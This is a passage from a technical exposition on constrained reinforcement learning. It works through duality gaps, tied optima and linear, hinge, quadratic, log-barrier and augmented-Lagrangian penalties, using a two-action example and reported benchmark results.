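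The assumption is hard to satisfy. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs the centre of a narrow bell curve can place it at steering angle A, at angle B or anywhere between them, but it can't choose A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time. This restriction is much like the designer's decision to rule out randomised policies, where the gap was 0.12.

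### The right coefficient can leave a tie

Even with no duality gap, solving the penalised problem at $\lambda^*$ may return the wrong policy. In the two-action example, a policy that plays A with probability $p$ has a penalised score of

$$0.6 + 0.4\,p - 0.4\,p = 0.6,$$

whatever $p$ is. An algorithm that maximises this score has no reason to prefer $p = 0.3$ to $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. It could return a policy that spends nothing or one that spends more than three times the budget, and in either case it would have solved its problem correctly.

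Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weights are enough, and shows that the penalised problem at $\lambda^*$ must have tied optima whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimum. With no duality gap, the constrained optimum is also optimal for the penalised problem at $\lambda^*$. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, these two optima must differ, and mixtures of them are also optimal.

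He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability 1/3, every strategy has an expected gain of zero, but only the uniform strategy is safe if the opponent then changes strategy. In a CMDP, the coefficient corresponds to the opponent. At $p = 0.3$, the Lagrangian is 0.72 for every $\lambda$, because the policy's cost equals the budget. At any other $p$, some change in $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian.

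How much a tie matters depends on the problem. With one constraint, at least one constrained optimum randomises between two actions in a single state. Always choosing one of those actions gives a deterministic policy at or under budget, and always choosing the other gives one at or over it. Both policies are optimal at $\lambda^*$. If runs rarely visit that state, the two policies have nearly the same cost, and either may be good enough. The two-action example is an extreme case because it has only one state, and the policy must randomise there.

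### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the tie includes every policy. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$.

The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. In the long run, the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements leave only a third of the time for $R_0$.

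A single reward can encode the requirements by giving 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. The weights are bonuses here because the requirements are minimums. The table shows what happens when $\lambda_1$ is the larger weight and when both weights equal 1.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
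| λ₁ above 1 and larger than λ₂ | stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| Both equal to 1 | anything | anything possible |

If $\lambda_2$ is larger, $R_1$ and $R_2$ swap roles. If the weights are equal but below 1, the agent spends half its time in $R_0$, which leaves too little for $R_1$ and $R_2$. If they are equal and above 1, the agent achieves the best long-run average by spending a zero fraction of its time in $R_0$.

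The constrained optimum is among the best policies only when $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, but at those weights the reward is 1 at every step, wherever the agent is. Even with the correct multipliers, the reward carries no information about the task, so all policies tie. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in this problem, finding the right policy among them is as hard as solving the constrained problem from the start.

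### When the constrained optimum is not even among the tied

In both examples so far, the constrained optimum is one of the penalised optima at $\lambda^*$. This can fail without the convexity behind the zero-gap theorem, as it does in the cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues, where the aim is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\varepsilon$.

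The cosine falls as $x$ grows and the sine rises, so the solution is to go as far as the limit allows, to $x^* = \arcsin \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $\pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.866. The penalised version minimises

$$\cos x + \lambda \sin x .$$

This function is concave on the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the endpoints. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$, so the minimizer jumps from one endpoint to the other at $\lambda = 1$. At this value of $\lambda$, the function equals 1 at both endpoints but $0.866 + 0.5 = 1.366$ at $x^*$, so $x^*$ is not a minimizer.

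Setting the penalty coefficient to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier doesn't recover the constrained optimum $x^*$ either. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the multiplier is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} = 0.577$. With this coefficient, the penalised function has zero slope at $x^*$, as the Lagrange conditions require, but $x^*$ is the function's maximum over the interval. Because the function is being minimised, $x^*$ is the worst point in the interval.

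There is also a duality gap. The best lower bound that any coefficient gives is $1 - \varepsilon = 0.5$, but the true minimum is 0.866. A random choice between the endpoints would reach the bound, since choosing $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.5 and $x = 0$ otherwise gives an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5. Policies in a CMDP can randomise in this way, which is why the theorem of Paternain and colleagues holds there. Averaging does not help when the single solution in use must satisfy the limit, as when a network has to fit in a phone's memory.

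Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check in advance whether fixed weights will miss the constrained solution. They miss it wherever the trade-off curve between objective and constraint is non-convex near the limit, and finding that part of the curve requires solving the constrained problem.

They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, reaching 54% at most, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They accept that a finer search of coefficients between 1 and 2.15 might find one that works, so the experiment is evidence that the right value is hard to find but doesn't show that none exists.

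In the cosine problem, adjusting the multiplier during the search and damping the adjustments recovered $x^*$ at every limit tested. Without enough damping, the multiplier and $x$ do not settle. The damped method is equivalent to adding a quadratic term to the Lagrangian, so it uses more than a weighted sum.

### Averaging policies

When the constrained optimum is among the tied policies, averaging can recover it. Suppose the two-action decision repeats many times, and after each decision the designer adds $\eta(\text{cost} - 0.3)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Playing A raises $\lambda$ by $0.7\eta$ and playing B lowers it by $0.3\eta$. The coefficient stays near 0.4 only if these changes cancel, which takes three plays of A for every seven of B. Each policy in the sequence always plays A or always plays B, but drawing one of them at random gives A with probability 0.3.

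Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average policy keeps the guarantees of the whole sequence if the sequence is long enough. But the designer may have to store every policy's network, because averaging the networks' weights does not generally produce a network that behaves like their average. With a single constraint, two policies are enough in principle, one from each side of $\lambda^*$ and both optimal at $\lambda^*$. The designer then has to measure their costs accurately and choose between them with the right probability at the start of each run. Averaging their action probabilities state by state would cause the same problem as in the corridor, where the averaged policy earned 1/4 instead of 1/2.

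### Carrying the multiplier as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input, a method they call state augmentation. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for each of many multiplier values, and the method doesn't search for the right one. When the trained agent acts, the multiplier starts at zero, then rises while the agent falls short of a requirement and decreases while the agent exceeds it, so it keeps a record of the shortfall.

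The experiment on the monitoring problem ran for 1,000 stretches of ten steps each. While the multiplier for $R_1$ was below 1, an agent in $R_1$ always left. Once it was above 1 and larger than the other multiplier, the agent always stayed. Neither behaviour meets the requirements, but switching between them brought the agent's share of time in $R_1$ to one third.

They also prove a general guarantee that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability one if some policy strictly meets every requirement, the rewards are bounded, and each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. Under the same conditions, its expected average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size and $B$ is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. For repeated play of the two-action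 example, $B$ is 0.7, so with a step size of 0.1 the expected average reward is at most 0.0245 below the optimal 0.72.

In a larger test, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

The policy is harder to train because it must cover a range of multipliers as well as the states of the environment. The agent must also keep measuring its costs and updating the multiplier after deployment, because any single policy in the sequence may not be close to optimal. The guarantee applies over the long run, so it suits long tasks with a running total, such as patrolling a building, but offers little for a task that an agent carries out once.

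### Adding an entropy bonus

A designer can also make the penalised problem prefer one mixture over the others. The *entropy* of a policy measures how random its choices are. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Adding $\tau$ times the entropy to the objective of the two-action example gives

$$0.6 + 0.4\,p - \lambda\,p + \tau\,\big[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

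For any $\tau > 0$, this is a strictly concave function of $p$, so it has exactly one maximum. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\lambda = 0.4 + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The target $p = 0.3$ therefore needs $\lambda = 0.4 + 0.847\,\tau$, which is about 0.485 when $\tau = 0.1$. The old value of 0.4 would now give $p = 0.5$, because only the entropy bonus would affect the choice.

The bonus also makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the coefficient. At $\tau = 0.1$, setting $\lambda$ too low or too high by 0.01 changes $p$ from 0.30 to 0.32 or 0.28. At $\tau = 0.01$, the same error changes it to 0.54 or 0.14. As $\tau$ shrinks further, the policy again jumps abruptly between always choosing A and always choosing B.

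The drawback of a larger bonus is that it rewards randomness everywhere, including where randomness doesn't help. Suppose a third action has a reward of 0.5 and zero cost, which makes it always worse than B. With $\tau = 0.1$, the policy chooses it $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, times as often as B. If $\lambda$ is set so that the policy chooses A with probability 0.3, the expected reward is 0.701 instead of 0.72. With $\tau = 0.01$, the loss almost disappears, but the policy is again sensitive to $\lambda$. In problems with many states, such a loss can occur in every state.

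In the monitoring problem, the bonus recovers the constrained optimum exactly. With both weights at 1, the objective differs between policies only in its entropy term, which is largest when the policy chooses evenly between the two moves at every step. This matches the constrained optimum only because the requirements are one third each, and different requirements would need different weights.

### Can a single reward express any goal?

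These failures bear on a dispute about the foundations of reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. If the hypothesis is right, some such reward should express a constrained problem, even if the usual penalty doesn't.

Szepesvári argues that constrained problems contradict a literal reading of the hypothesis. His objection applies to every reward function on the same states and actions, not only to weighted sums of reward and cost. In the two-action example, $p = 0.3$ is optimal only if A and B have the same expected reward, and then every other $p$ is optimal too.

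Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best. They do so because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to compare the imperfect policies that training might produce. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if the ranking follows some fixed weighted sum of them.

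One of the rankings they consider orders policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by a second reward. They show that no single reward reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. In the two-action example, the designer ranks $p = 0.3$ above both $p = 0$, which earns less, and $p = 1$, which breaks the budget. No single reward can produce that order, because the expected total is a straight line in $p$ and so can't be higher at $p = 0.3$ than at both ends.

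The result depends on that demanding definition of a task. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the task is only to make a given policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, but the designer must already know the policy to write this reward down.

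The best defence of the hypothesis is *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023). It treats a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories, and shows that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same step before two possible futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

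Constrained goals violate *independence*, one of the classical axioms. It requires that someone who prefers one option to another also prefers a lottery that includes the first option to the same lottery with the second in its place. A designer with a budget of 0.3 prefers B to A, because A alone is over budget. Suppose the choice arises 30% of the time and B happens otherwise. Choosing A is then within budget and raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.72, so the designer prefers A. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal in a small environment with two successive moves.

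This gives a defender of the hypothesis good grounds to reply that the goal is at fault. If A harms someone, the harm is no smaller because other runs, involving other people, were harmless. A fixed penalty per unit of harm treats every case alike, while a limit on average harm permits an action in 30% of runs that it would rule out if there were only one run. The reply is much weaker when the limit is on a shared total, such as a factory's emissions for the year. How much the factory may emit today should then depend on what it emits on other days, and a preference that satisfies independence can't reflect that.

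The two sides agree on the mathematics, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a single reward. Szepesvári's argument assumes that the state space stays the same, whereas state augmentation adds the multiplier to the state and then trains on an ordinary reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) takes a similar route for a class of problems that includes CMDPs. No stationary reward can express these goals in general, but the paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another chooses the costs. The policy player faces an ordinary reward at each stage, but the other player keeps changing it. Szepesvári concludes that better methods for single-reward problems are also useful for constrained ones, as long as another procedure keeps adjusting the coefficients.

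## How does the form of the penalty change where the optimum lands?

A linear penalty has the same coefficient however much a policy costs, which is why the policy in the two-action example jumps from never playing A to always playing it. A designer can avoid the jump by penalising the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget. Training then maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \phi\big(J_C(\pi)\big),$$

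where $\phi$ never decreases as expected cost rises. The slope of $\phi$ at the policy's current cost acts as the coefficient, so the coefficient changes as the policy changes. Because $\phi$ applies to an average over runs and not to single actions, the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. This is also why such a penalty can make $p = 0.3$ the only best policy, which no reward for single actions can do.

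As in Everett's theorem, a penalised optimum is still the best policy for a budget equal to its own cost. The choice of $\phi$ only determines which budget that is. If $\phi$ is smooth and convex, the optimum is at the cost where the slope of $\phi$ equals the shadow price. Below that cost, one more unit adds more reward than penalty, and above it, one more unit adds more penalty than reward. In the two-action example, the shadow price is 0.4 whenever $p$ is below 1, so we can find the optimum by solving $\phi'(p) = 0.4$.

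### Quadratic, hinge and log-barrier penalties

The quadratic penalty is

$$\phi = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)^2 .$$

Above the budget, its slope in the example is $\rho\,(p - 0.3)$, which equals 0.4 at

$$p = 0.3 + \frac{0.4}{\rho}.$$

The policy always exceeds the budget, because the penalty's slope is zero at the budget and so a small violation adds almost no penalty. The policy plays A with probability 0.4 when $\rho = 4$ and 0.31 when $\rho = 40$. In any CMDP with no duality gap, the violation is at most $\lambda^*/\rho$, since the shadow price never increases as the budget grows. The violation approaches zero only as $\rho$ grows without limit.

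The hinge penalty removes the square:

$$\phi = \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The hinge penalty's slope jumps from 0 to $\kappa$ at the budget. If $\kappa$ is above 0.4, the score rises with $p$ until $p = 0.3$ and then falls, so the optimum is exactly $p = 0.3$. If $\kappa$ is below 0.4, the penalty is too weak and the policy always plays A. The hinge is an *exact* penalty, meaning that a finite coefficient recovers the constrained optimum with no error.

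A log barrier discourages the policy from getting close to the budget:

$$\phi = -\mu\,\ln\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The slope is $\mu/(0.3 - p)$, which gives

$$p = 0.3 - \frac{\mu}{0.4}$$

as long as $\mu$ is below 0.12. The policy stays within budget but earns $\mu$ less reward than the constrained optimum. In any CMDP, the loss from one such barrier is at most $\mu$. The effective coefficient at the optimum is $\mu$ divided by the unused budget, and the bound on penalty error is the coefficient times the unused budget.

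The barrier's main restriction is that its logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the budget. Training therefore has to start from a policy that already complies, and the method can't be used with a budget of zero when costs can't be negative.

### Correcting the quadratic penalty with a multiplier

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the quadratic term but adds a multiplier $\lambda$ that carries over from one round of optimisation to the next. In the form given by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, each round maximises

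$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big].$$

The multiplier then changes to $\max(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi) - d))$.

With $\rho = 4$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the first round is an ordinary quadratic penalty and gives $p = 0.4$. The violation of 0.1 raises the multiplier to $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. In the second round, the slope of the penalty is $0.4 + 4\,(p - 0.3)$, which equals 0.4 at $p = 0.3$. The violation is now zero, so the multiplier stops changing.

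A linear penalty with a coefficient of 0.4 leaves every policy tied, but here the quadratic term breaks the tie. The penalty starts to rise at $p = 0.2$, before the policy reaches its budget, and then steepens. The coefficient $\rho$ does not need to be large either. With $\rho = 0.5$, the first round gives $p = 1$, the second gives 0.4 and the third gives 0.3. Problems in which the shadow price varies with the budget generally take more rounds.

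| Penalty | Probability of A | Amount over budget | Penalty error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ρ = 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Hinge, any κ above 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Log barrier, μ = 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, ρ = 4, second round | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a finite hinge coefficient is enough

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method called P3O on the hinge. Their exactness theorem states that the constrained problem and the hinge-penalised problem have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. With one constraint, the proof compares an arbitrary policy $\pi$ with the constrained optimum $\pi_C$:

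$$\begin{aligned}
J_R(\pi) - \kappa\max(0,\, J_C(\pi) - d)
&\le J_R(\pi) - \lambda^*\max(0,\, J_C(\pi) - d)\\
&\le J_R(\pi) - \lambda^*\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\\
&\le J_R(\pi_C).
\end{aligned}$$

The first step replaces $\kappa$ with the smaller $\lambda^*$. The second holds because $\max(0, x)$ is at least $x$. The third holds because $\pi_C$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and that maximum is $J_R(\pi_C)$. Since $\pi_C$ satisfies the constraint, its penalised score is also $J_R(\pi_C)$, so no policy has a higher penalised score.

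$\kappa$ must be strictly greater than $\lambda^*$ to rule out ties with policies over budget, because the first inequality is then strict for them. The theorem also holds when the two are equal, but that can allow ties. At $\kappa = \lambda^* = 0.4$, every $p$ from 0.3 to 1 scores 0.72.

The designer can choose a sufficient $\kappa$ without knowing $\lambda^*$. For any policy strictly within budget, $\lambda^*$ is at most the difference between the highest possible reward and that policy's reward, divided by that policy's unused budget. Always playing B earns 0.6 and leaves 0.3 unused, so $\lambda^*$ is at most $(1 - 0.6)/0.3 \approx 1.33$, and any $\kappa$ above this bound is enough. The bound is loose here, since $\lambda^*$ is actually 0.4.

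The last step of the proof requires a zero duality gap, which may not hold with a neural network. In the cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues, with $\sin x$ limited to 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.577. The hinge recovers the solution $x^* = \pi/6$ only if $\kappa$ is above 1.73, three times the multiplier. At a lower $\kappa$, the endpoint $x = \pi/2$ scores better. A linear penalty does worse than the hinge here because it misses $x^*$ at every coefficient.

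### Rounding off the corner

The hinge has no effect until the policy exceeds its budget, and then it applies at full strength. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sudden change makes training unstable near the budget. Their method, IP3O, keeps the hinge above the budget but replaces the flat part below it with a curve:

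$$\phi = \kappa\,\alpha\,\big(e^{(J_C(\pi)-d)/\alpha} - 1\big) \quad \text{if } J_C(\pi) < d .$$

This is negative, so the policy receives a bonus for unused budget, which levels off at $\kappa\alpha$.

Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same exactness guarantee as the hinge. The two-action example contradicts this. For $\kappa$ above 0.4, the slope of the curve equals 0.4 at

$$p = 0.3 - \alpha\,\ln\frac{\kappa}{0.4},$$

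as long as this isn't negative. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy plays A with probability 0.21 and earns 0.683 instead of 0.72. Their proof assumes that the bonus is never more than $\lambda^*$ times the unused budget. At this policy the bonus is 0.06, and $\lambda^*$ times the unused budget is only 0.037.

IP3O is therefore better understood as a hinge with a safety margin, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. This fits the paper's experiments with two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, which had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit too often. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations.

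### Penalties for reaching a failure state

When the budget is zero, even a linear penalty can be exact. With a budget of zero in the two-action example, the constrained optimum would be to always play B, and every $\lambda$ above 0.4 gives that policy.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for deterministic systems that must never enter certain failure states, such as a robot that must not fall over. Other states make failure unavoidable, such as when the robot has tipped too far to recover. The theorem requires that failure follows from every such state within some fixed number of steps $T$. There is then a finite penalty above which every penalised optimum avoids failure whenever possible and is optimal for the constrained problem.

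The reason is that a failure at most $T$ steps away, with penalty $K$, lowers the discounted total by at least $\gamma^T K$. Let $G$ be an upper bound on the reward the agent can collect on the way to failure, and let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest value, over all states from which failure is avoidable, of acting optimally without failing. Leaving out a correction for the step on which the agent gives up its safety, the penalty has to satisfy

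$$K > \frac{G - V_{\min}}{\gamma^{T}} .$$

With $T = 100$, dividing by $\gamma^T$ multiplies the required penalty by 2.7 if the discount factor is 0.99 and by about 38,000 if it is 0.9. If there were no limit on the time to failure, an agent could postpone failure for so long that discounting made any fixed penalty negligible.

The result doesn't extend to constraints that allow a small but non-zero risk. The best policy may then have to randomise, and a fixed penalty can at best make it tie with other policies, as $\lambda = 0.4$ does in the two-action example.

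Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to such problems. This holds for a fixed penalty per failure, but a hinge penalty on the policy's average risk can meet the risk budget exactly with a finite coefficient. The hinge penalty requires an estimate of average risk, while a penalty per failure only requires detecting each failure.

### P3O on benchmark tasks

P3O adds a hinge penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects runs with the current policy and then makes a limited change to it, favouring actions that turned out better than expected. The penalty applies to the new policy's estimated violation. This estimate comes from the old policy's runs, so it doesn't account for the new policy visiting different states.

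Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most of order $\kappa\, m\sqrt{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. A larger $\kappa$ ensures exactness in theory but can also amplify the error of each update. To address this, they suggest either raising $\kappa$ gradually to a maximum or rescaling the estimated advantages of actions so that the same $\kappa$ works across tasks.

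P3O was compared with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on two simulated tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving around a wide circle but had to limit the time it spent outside a smaller safe region. In PointGather, an agent collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO solves an approximation of the constrained problem at each update, PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a linear coefficient during training, and FOCOPS finds an improved policy and then fits the network to it. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

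| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

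P3O earned 9% more reward than the next best method on AntCircle and 31% more on PointGather. Part of the advantage on AntCircle probably comes from using more of the cost budget, since PPO-Lagrangian left almost half of it unused. On PointGather, P3O's average cost was slightly above the limit, but the difference is well within the confidence interval.

A third task had separate limits on entering hazards and hitting pillars. When P3O penalised only one of these costs, the other exceeded its limit. When it used a hinge penalty for each, both costs ended within their limits, but the reward was lower.

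### A penalty on a noisy estimate is biased

The exactness theorem assumes that the expected cost is known, but training estimates it from a batch of runs. A linear penalty is unaffected on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. They don't cancel with a hinge penalty. When the true expected cost is at the budget, an overestimate adds to the penalty, but an underestimate leaves it at zero.

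Suppose the policy plays A with probability exactly 0.3, and each estimate averages the costs of 100 decisions. Each cost is 0 or 1, so the estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100} = 0.046 .$$

For a roughly normal error, the mean of the positive part is 0.4 times the standard deviation. The hinge therefore averages about 0.018, although the true violation is zero. This bias shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples.

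The bias also moves the optimum. One extra play of A in a batch increases the reported penalty only if the other 99 decisions already include at least 30 plays of A. The slope of the average reported penalty is therefore $\kappa$ times the probability that they do, and the optimum lies where that slope is 0.4.

| κ | Optimum with exact costs | Optimum with batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
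| 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With noisy estimates, the hinge penalty is no longer exact. Its optimum exceeds the budget when the coefficient is small and falls below it when the coefficient is large.

In the extreme case, a batch contains one decision, and the hinge subtracts $0.7\kappa$ for every play of A and nothing for B. The penalty is then linear again, so the policy jumps from always playing A to never playing it at $\kappa = 0.57$. A designer who applies the hinge to each run separately and then averages the results unintentionally makes the penalty linear in the same way, whatever the batch size.

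Noise can also make a log barrier fail, because the estimated cost can exceed the budget when the true cost does not, and the logarithm is then undefined. This may partly explain why IPO, a log-barrier method, exceeded the cost limit of 25 on eight of nine tasks in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, with average costs between 25.6 and 34.7 on those eight.

### Constrained exploration with a quadratic penalty

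The same problem arises with quadratic penalties. The gradient of the penalty, which training uses to adjust the policy, is

$$\rho\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)\,\nabla J_C(\pi).$$

Both the violation and $\nabla J_C(\pi)$ are unknown. If training estimates both from the same batch, the errors in the two estimates are correlated, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. The usual remedies are to collect extra samples at each step or to keep a running average of past estimates.

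Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, accept this bias and prove how large a batch must be to keep the bias small. Their agent receives no reward from the environment and instead tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible over states and actions, subject to a limit on cost or on its distance from an expert's behaviour.

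Their method first estimates from a batch how often the policy visits each state-action pair. It then computes how a small change in each frequency would affect the objective and the penalty, and uses the results as temporary rewards for one ordinary policy-gradient step on the same batch. For a cost limit, the temporary reward from the penalty is

$$-\rho\,\max\big(0,\; \hat J_C - d\big)\,c(s,a),$$

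where $\hat J_C$ is the estimated cost. This is a linear penalty whose coefficient is recomputed from each batch.

To bring the final policy within $\varepsilon$ of both the best objective value and the limit, the designer has to raise the coefficient in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, because a quadratic penalty leaves a violation of up to $\lambda^*/\rho$. The proof then requires batches of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. That is about $1/\varepsilon^6$ runs in total, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the total by about 64. Based on their experiments, Wolf and colleagues say the batch size is probably larger than necessary. The guarantee covers the final policy, so the designer doesn't have to average many policies to get one that meets the limit.

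They compared the method on two tasks with a tuned primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier alongside the policy. One task was a small grid world. In the other, SafeCartpole, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole while keeping the cart within a set range. The table shows the share of policies late in training that were within a given distance of the limit.

| Task and tolerance | Quadratic penalty | Primal-dual |
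|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole, 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| SafeCartpole, 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |

The final result in the grid world depended little on the coefficient once it was large enough to enforce the limit. But training took longer with a larger coefficient, about 5,000 epochs at a coefficient of 1 and 10,000 at 100.

### The case against large coefficients

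Belouadah and colleagues are more critical of penalty methods. They argue that smooth penalties become exact only as the coefficient grows without bound, and that exact penalties such as P3O's still need a sufficiently large one. They expect large coefficients to amplify gradient noise in deep reinforcement learning and make policies too conservative. The sampled hinge also becomes more conservative in the two-action example, where raising $\kappa$ from 4 to 20 lowers the optimum from 0.24 to 0.21.

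They also object that a single coefficient ignores how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's parameters. Where the response is steep, a given coefficient can push the policy far past the budget, and where it is flat, the same coefficient corrects the violation too slowly. Their method, CSPO, combines an ordinary multiplier with a quadratic penalty scaled to this response:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad g = J_C(\pi) - d .$$

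Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation, between 0 and 1, that a correction step is meant to remove. The extra term and its gradient are zero for any policy within budget, so the term doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. The multiplier determines where training settles, so the extra term only has to speed up the return to the budget.

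CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, and it often recovered from violations faster than other methods. On PointGoal, a navigation task, it took 3.1 epochs on average to return to the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.1 for APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO took 8.2 epochs and APPO took 3.2.

Results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, allow a direct comparison of several forms of penalty.

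| Method | Form | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | multiplier and scaled quadratic | 1,692 ± 70 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| P3O, κ = 20 | hinge | 1,255 ± 246 | 24.4 ± 1.7 |
| APPO | augmented Lagrangian | 1,230 ± 306 | 23.6 ± 3.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusted linear coefficient | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 ± 7.1 |
| IPO | log barrier | 186 ± 9 | 27.1 ± 2.8 |

P3O's cost was just under the limit, as the exactness theorem predicts. But CSPO earned about a third more reward at less than a third of the cost, so P3O's policy was far from the best one within the limit. P3O fell short because of its training, not because the penalty moved the optimum.

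This fits the argument that large coefficients make optimisation harder, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $\kappa$, because the methods differ in other ways and P3O ran with only one value of $\kappa$. Zhang and colleagues found P3O stable over a wide range of $\kappa$, and in the grid world a coefficient well above the necessary value mainly slowed training.

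## How is the coefficient set during training?

Practitioners usually set a fixed coefficient by guessing a value, training, measuring the cost and guessing again. The table shows the seven training runs in a bisection search by Ramirez and colleagues. The search aimed to keep 50% of the weights, give or take one percentage point, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Training | Coefficient | Weights kept |
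|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the range | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end of the range | 1 | 25.3% |
| First bisection step | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| Second | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Third | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Fourth | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Fifth | 0.221 | 50.5% |

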